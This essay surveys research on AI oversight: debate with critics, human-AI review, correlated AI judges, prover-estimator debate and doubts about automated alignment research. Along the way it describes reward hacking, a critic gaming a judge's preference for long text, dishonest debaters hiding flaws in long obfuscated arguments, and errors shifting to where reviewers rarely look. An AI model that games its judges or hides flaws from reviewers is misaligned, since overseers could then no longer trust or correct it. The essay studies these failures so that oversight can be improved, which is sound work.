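In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judges' scores by 14 to 16 percentage points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. It made no clear difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. Where it didn't help, judges tended to summarise the critic's argument without testing it. This is a reasonable hypothesis about why the results differed, but it rests on only five pairings and needs more tests.

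Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. At least for finding errors, debate therefore looks more like an ordinary second review than a trial. An organiser could skip the rebuttals and spend the money on checking the first objection properly.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied what happens when developers use the judge's verdicts to train a model. The danger is reward hacking, in which a model learns to please the judge without doing the task well. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge, either with or without a critic, and compared both with a version trained on the correct answers:

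| Training | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the first and last rows:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 45%

The gain in accuracy is only two points. The more important result is that accuracy stayed near its peak as training with the critic continued, whereas it declined without the critic. In most real tasks nobody has the correct answers, so developers couldn't tell when to stop training before accuracy declined.

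The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long text. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Limiting objections to 150 words stopped this, but it could also prevent a critic from explaining a complicated flaw, such as one involving two distant parts of a program.

### People and AI reviewing together

Bridgers, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish two ways of combining human and AI reviewers. In rater assistance, a person gives the verdict with an AI's help. In hybridisation, the two work separately, and a rule determines whose verdict to use in each case. For example, the rule might select the AI's verdict only when the AI is confident.

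Oversight sometimes improves when human and AI verdicts are combined, or when AI assists human reviewers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that fact-checking was more accurate when human and AI verdicts were combined according to the AI's confidence than when people or the AI worked alone. AI assistance also helped people, but they relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust.

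A much larger study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks from six fields. People and AI made different mistakes, so combining their judgments could in principle have helped a great deal, but the rules the researchers tested improved little, on average, on the better of the two. With AI assistance, people corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even when their overall accuracy rose.

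To see how both can happen at once, suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 answers right:

| | Correct answers accepted, out of 90 | Errors caught, out of 10 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 70 | 6 | 76% |
| Person with assistance | 85 | 3 | 88% |

The assistance raises this invented person's accuracy by 12 points but halves the detection rate. An organiser who measures only accuracy would adopt the assistance without noticing that the person now misses more of the AI's mistakes.

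Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, found a similar problem. They gave 192 people difficult questions on law, medicine and an invented language, along with access to a language model that answered exactly 75% of the questions correctly. After talking to it, people were right 71% of the time, so they would have done slightly better by accepting its first answer. But when the model was wrong, those who had first read its arguments for both possible answers did better than those who hadn't. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, but it is some evidence that seeing the opposing case helps people catch errors.

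### Arguments with no flaw anyone can find

Debate depends on the critic being able to point to a mistake. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reported that a dishonest debater could often prevent this. When people debated physics questions before human judges, a debater could build a long argument for a false answer without either side knowing which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this an obfuscated argument.

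Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number built so that its factors are extremely hard to find. To argue that it has no smaller factors, a dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims, that no prime factors are below X and that none are above it. The honest debater can prove by another method that at least one claim is false, but may not be able to tell which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so hard. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart from honest ones.

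Suppose the bank's AI argues in 1,000 steps that its software never charges anyone twice, and one step is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will miss the error 98% of the time. The judge would also find no errors in a sound argument, so a clean check reveals almost nothing. If the critic doesn't know where the flaw is either, it can only insist that there is one, and a dishonest critic could say the same about a sound argument.

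Barnes and Christiano think the problem limits amplification as well as debate, because a worker who answers one subquestion would usually see a good step. They conclude that an argument deserves trust only if it is short enough for someone to find any flaw, or robust enough to hold despite a few. Judges could reject an AI's argument for its length alone, as Google's reviewers can with a code change, but they would also reject some long arguments that are correct.

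One reply, called doubly-efficient debate, requires the AI to write out the entire argument in a form people could check. An honest debater can then always win without needing much more computing power. But the bank would need complete documentation of how and why every piece of the software works, which would give up much of the efficiency that made debate attractive.

### Doubting an argument without finding the flaw

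Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose another solution, prover-estimator debate. For the bank's software, it would work roughly as follows:

1. The prover claims that the software never charges twice, and divides this into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
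4. The debate continues on that claim in the same way, until a person can judge the result.

The estimator does not have to locate the error. If neither system can find it, the estimator can assign modest probabilities to many claims, and the prover cannot show that any one of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an honest estimator can defeat a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover.

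But an estimator can also defeat some true arguments. Suppose an argument has 100 independent steps, all of them essential. If each step is 99.9% likely to be right, the whole argument has a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the estimator lowers each step's probability to 99%, the total falls to about 37%, and the prover could hardly show that any single estimate was wrong.

An honest prover therefore needs an argument whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences, a condition that Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. Suppose the bank has three independent tests, any one of which would establish the claim. If each is 80% likely to be reliable, the chance that at least one is reliable is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99%. Lowering each estimate to 70% reduces that chance only to about 97%.

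This is an advance because an argument with a hidden flaw no longer wins by default. But the protocol can't distinguish a true argument from a false one if both are unstable, so it rejects both. How much this limits the protocol depends on how often honest systems can find stable arguments, which a proof can't settle. An earlier version of the paper also defined the stability condition incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the researchers later found and fixed the error.

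### Pieces that are hard to judge and hard to recombine

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that splitting a question may not be enough for some of the most important uses of oversight. The paper considers a plan in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next generation of AI is safe. This research would produce an estimate of the probability that the new system isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The argument assumes that the agents aren't trying to sabotage the research.

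One difficulty with dividing up the oversight of AI is that some of the pieces still need contested judgment. Someone might have to decide how far the results of an experiment on a small model, deliberately trained to misbehave, apply to a far more capable one. Experts could understand every detail of the experiment and still disagree, as grant reviewers do about a proposal's importance. Most oversight schemes depend on one person being able to give a clear and correct answer to each small question.

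The second difficulty is putting the answers back together. Suppose ten studies all indicate that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If they are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is

0.2¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 10 million

Suppose ten studies share an assumption about how AI systems work, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, which would make all ten misleading. The chance that they are all misleading is then at least 10%. If the assumption is false, the combined estimate would be badly wrong even if every reviewer assessed their study correctly.

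This is a cross-part error in the evidence, and comparing the studies in pairs may not reveal it. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of studies can depend on one another even when no two of them do, like the battery, heater and radio in the earlier example. Reviewing only a few key studies would make the connections easier to follow, but the conclusion would then depend on whoever chose the studies.

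They concede that splitting a task is still useful if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, and they consider it an open question how often this is true of safety research. It is true of the bank's software, where "Does the service ignore repeated requests?" is far easier to answer than "Is the change safe?" But judging how well an experiment predicts a future system's behaviour may be nearly as hard as judging whether that system is safe.

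The paper argues convincingly against trusting a probability merely because careful people checked every component of it, but it doesn't measure how large the resulting errors would be. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this with questions only experts can answer, or with finished research whose results the AI hasn't seen. They also suggest having one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help.

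### Where the comparison with human institutions fails

An AI system may place errors where reviewers are unlikely to look, even without intending to, because its developers train it to produce work that reviewers approve. Suppose its work contains ten obvious errors, which reviewers catch 80% of the time, and ten subtle ones, which they catch 10% of the time. Reviewers find nine of the 20, a detection rate of 45%. If training removes exactly the kinds of errors they found, two obvious errors and nine subtle ones remain. The same reviewers would now find

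0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 9 = 2.5 of 11, or about 23%

The work has improved, but reviewers are now half as effective at finding the remaining flaws. Human authors also learn what reviewers object to, but training can apply this pressure to AI far more often and more systematically, so detection rates measured on human work are a poor guide to detection rates on AI work.

Copied reviewers are also less independent than colleagues. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how far the errors of repeated AI judges coincide. On one test, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for copies of models from one family, and about 0.7 for another family. By a standard formula, the average of n verdicts with correlation r is as precise as

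n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent verdicts. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.95 are therefore worth only about 1.05 independent ones.

The same study found that panels of different models still did worse than they would have if the models' errors had been independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

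Carro and colleagues found a clearer benefit from mixing models when the judges discussed a case. They gave some judges true beliefs and others false ones. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up their view 16.5% of the time, while judges in an incorrect minority switched to the correct view 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with assigned personalities, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Mixed panels therefore seem preferable when judges discuss a case, but an organiser shouldn't count their votes as independent evidence.

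Human institutions have also improved by learning from disasters, as aviation authorities did after the 737 MAX crashes. Bowkis and colleagues argue that developers can't rely on this for very capable AI, because one dangerous system, once released, could cause a catastrophe before anyone found the mistake in its safety assessment. This matters less for the bank's software, because the bank can refund a double charge and repair the code.

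### Advantages of AI reviewers

In other ways, AI reviewers are easier to organise than people. Their reviews are cheap enough to repeat, and organisers can measure their detection rates on a scale that was never practical before. The Lucent experiment took 18 months to cover 88 inspections, whereas Carro and colleagues analysed more than 75,000 judgments by AI models. At that scale, an organiser could plant thousands of errors, including many that span two or three parts, and learn which kinds each model misses. The planted errors should include some real ones that earlier reviews missed.

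Organisers can also keep AI reviewers from seeing one another's reports, which is difficult with human colleagues who share an office. Separating the reviewers can't remove blind spots they share.

Barnes and Christiano describe another method that no human institution can use. When a debater makes an ambiguous claim, the organiser can save a copy of that debater and question it later, without telling it how the argument has developed since. If the debater then changes its account of what it meant, the copy's answers will expose the inconsistency. The bank could ask a saved copy of its AI what it assumed about late replies when it wrote the app. This could reveal mismatched assumptions that were never written down, but it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, since the copy may not know where the flaw is.

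Because AI reviews are easy to repeat, an organiser could also compare parts that no human team has time to compare. For example, an AI could read all 499,500 pairs of documents in NASA's rocket review. But if it raised a false alarm on 1% of them, engineers would receive about 5,000 mistaken reports. A second model could try to refute each report before a person saw it, as in a one-round debate. The organiser would have to test that model on planted contradictions too, because it might dismiss real contradictions along with the false alarms.
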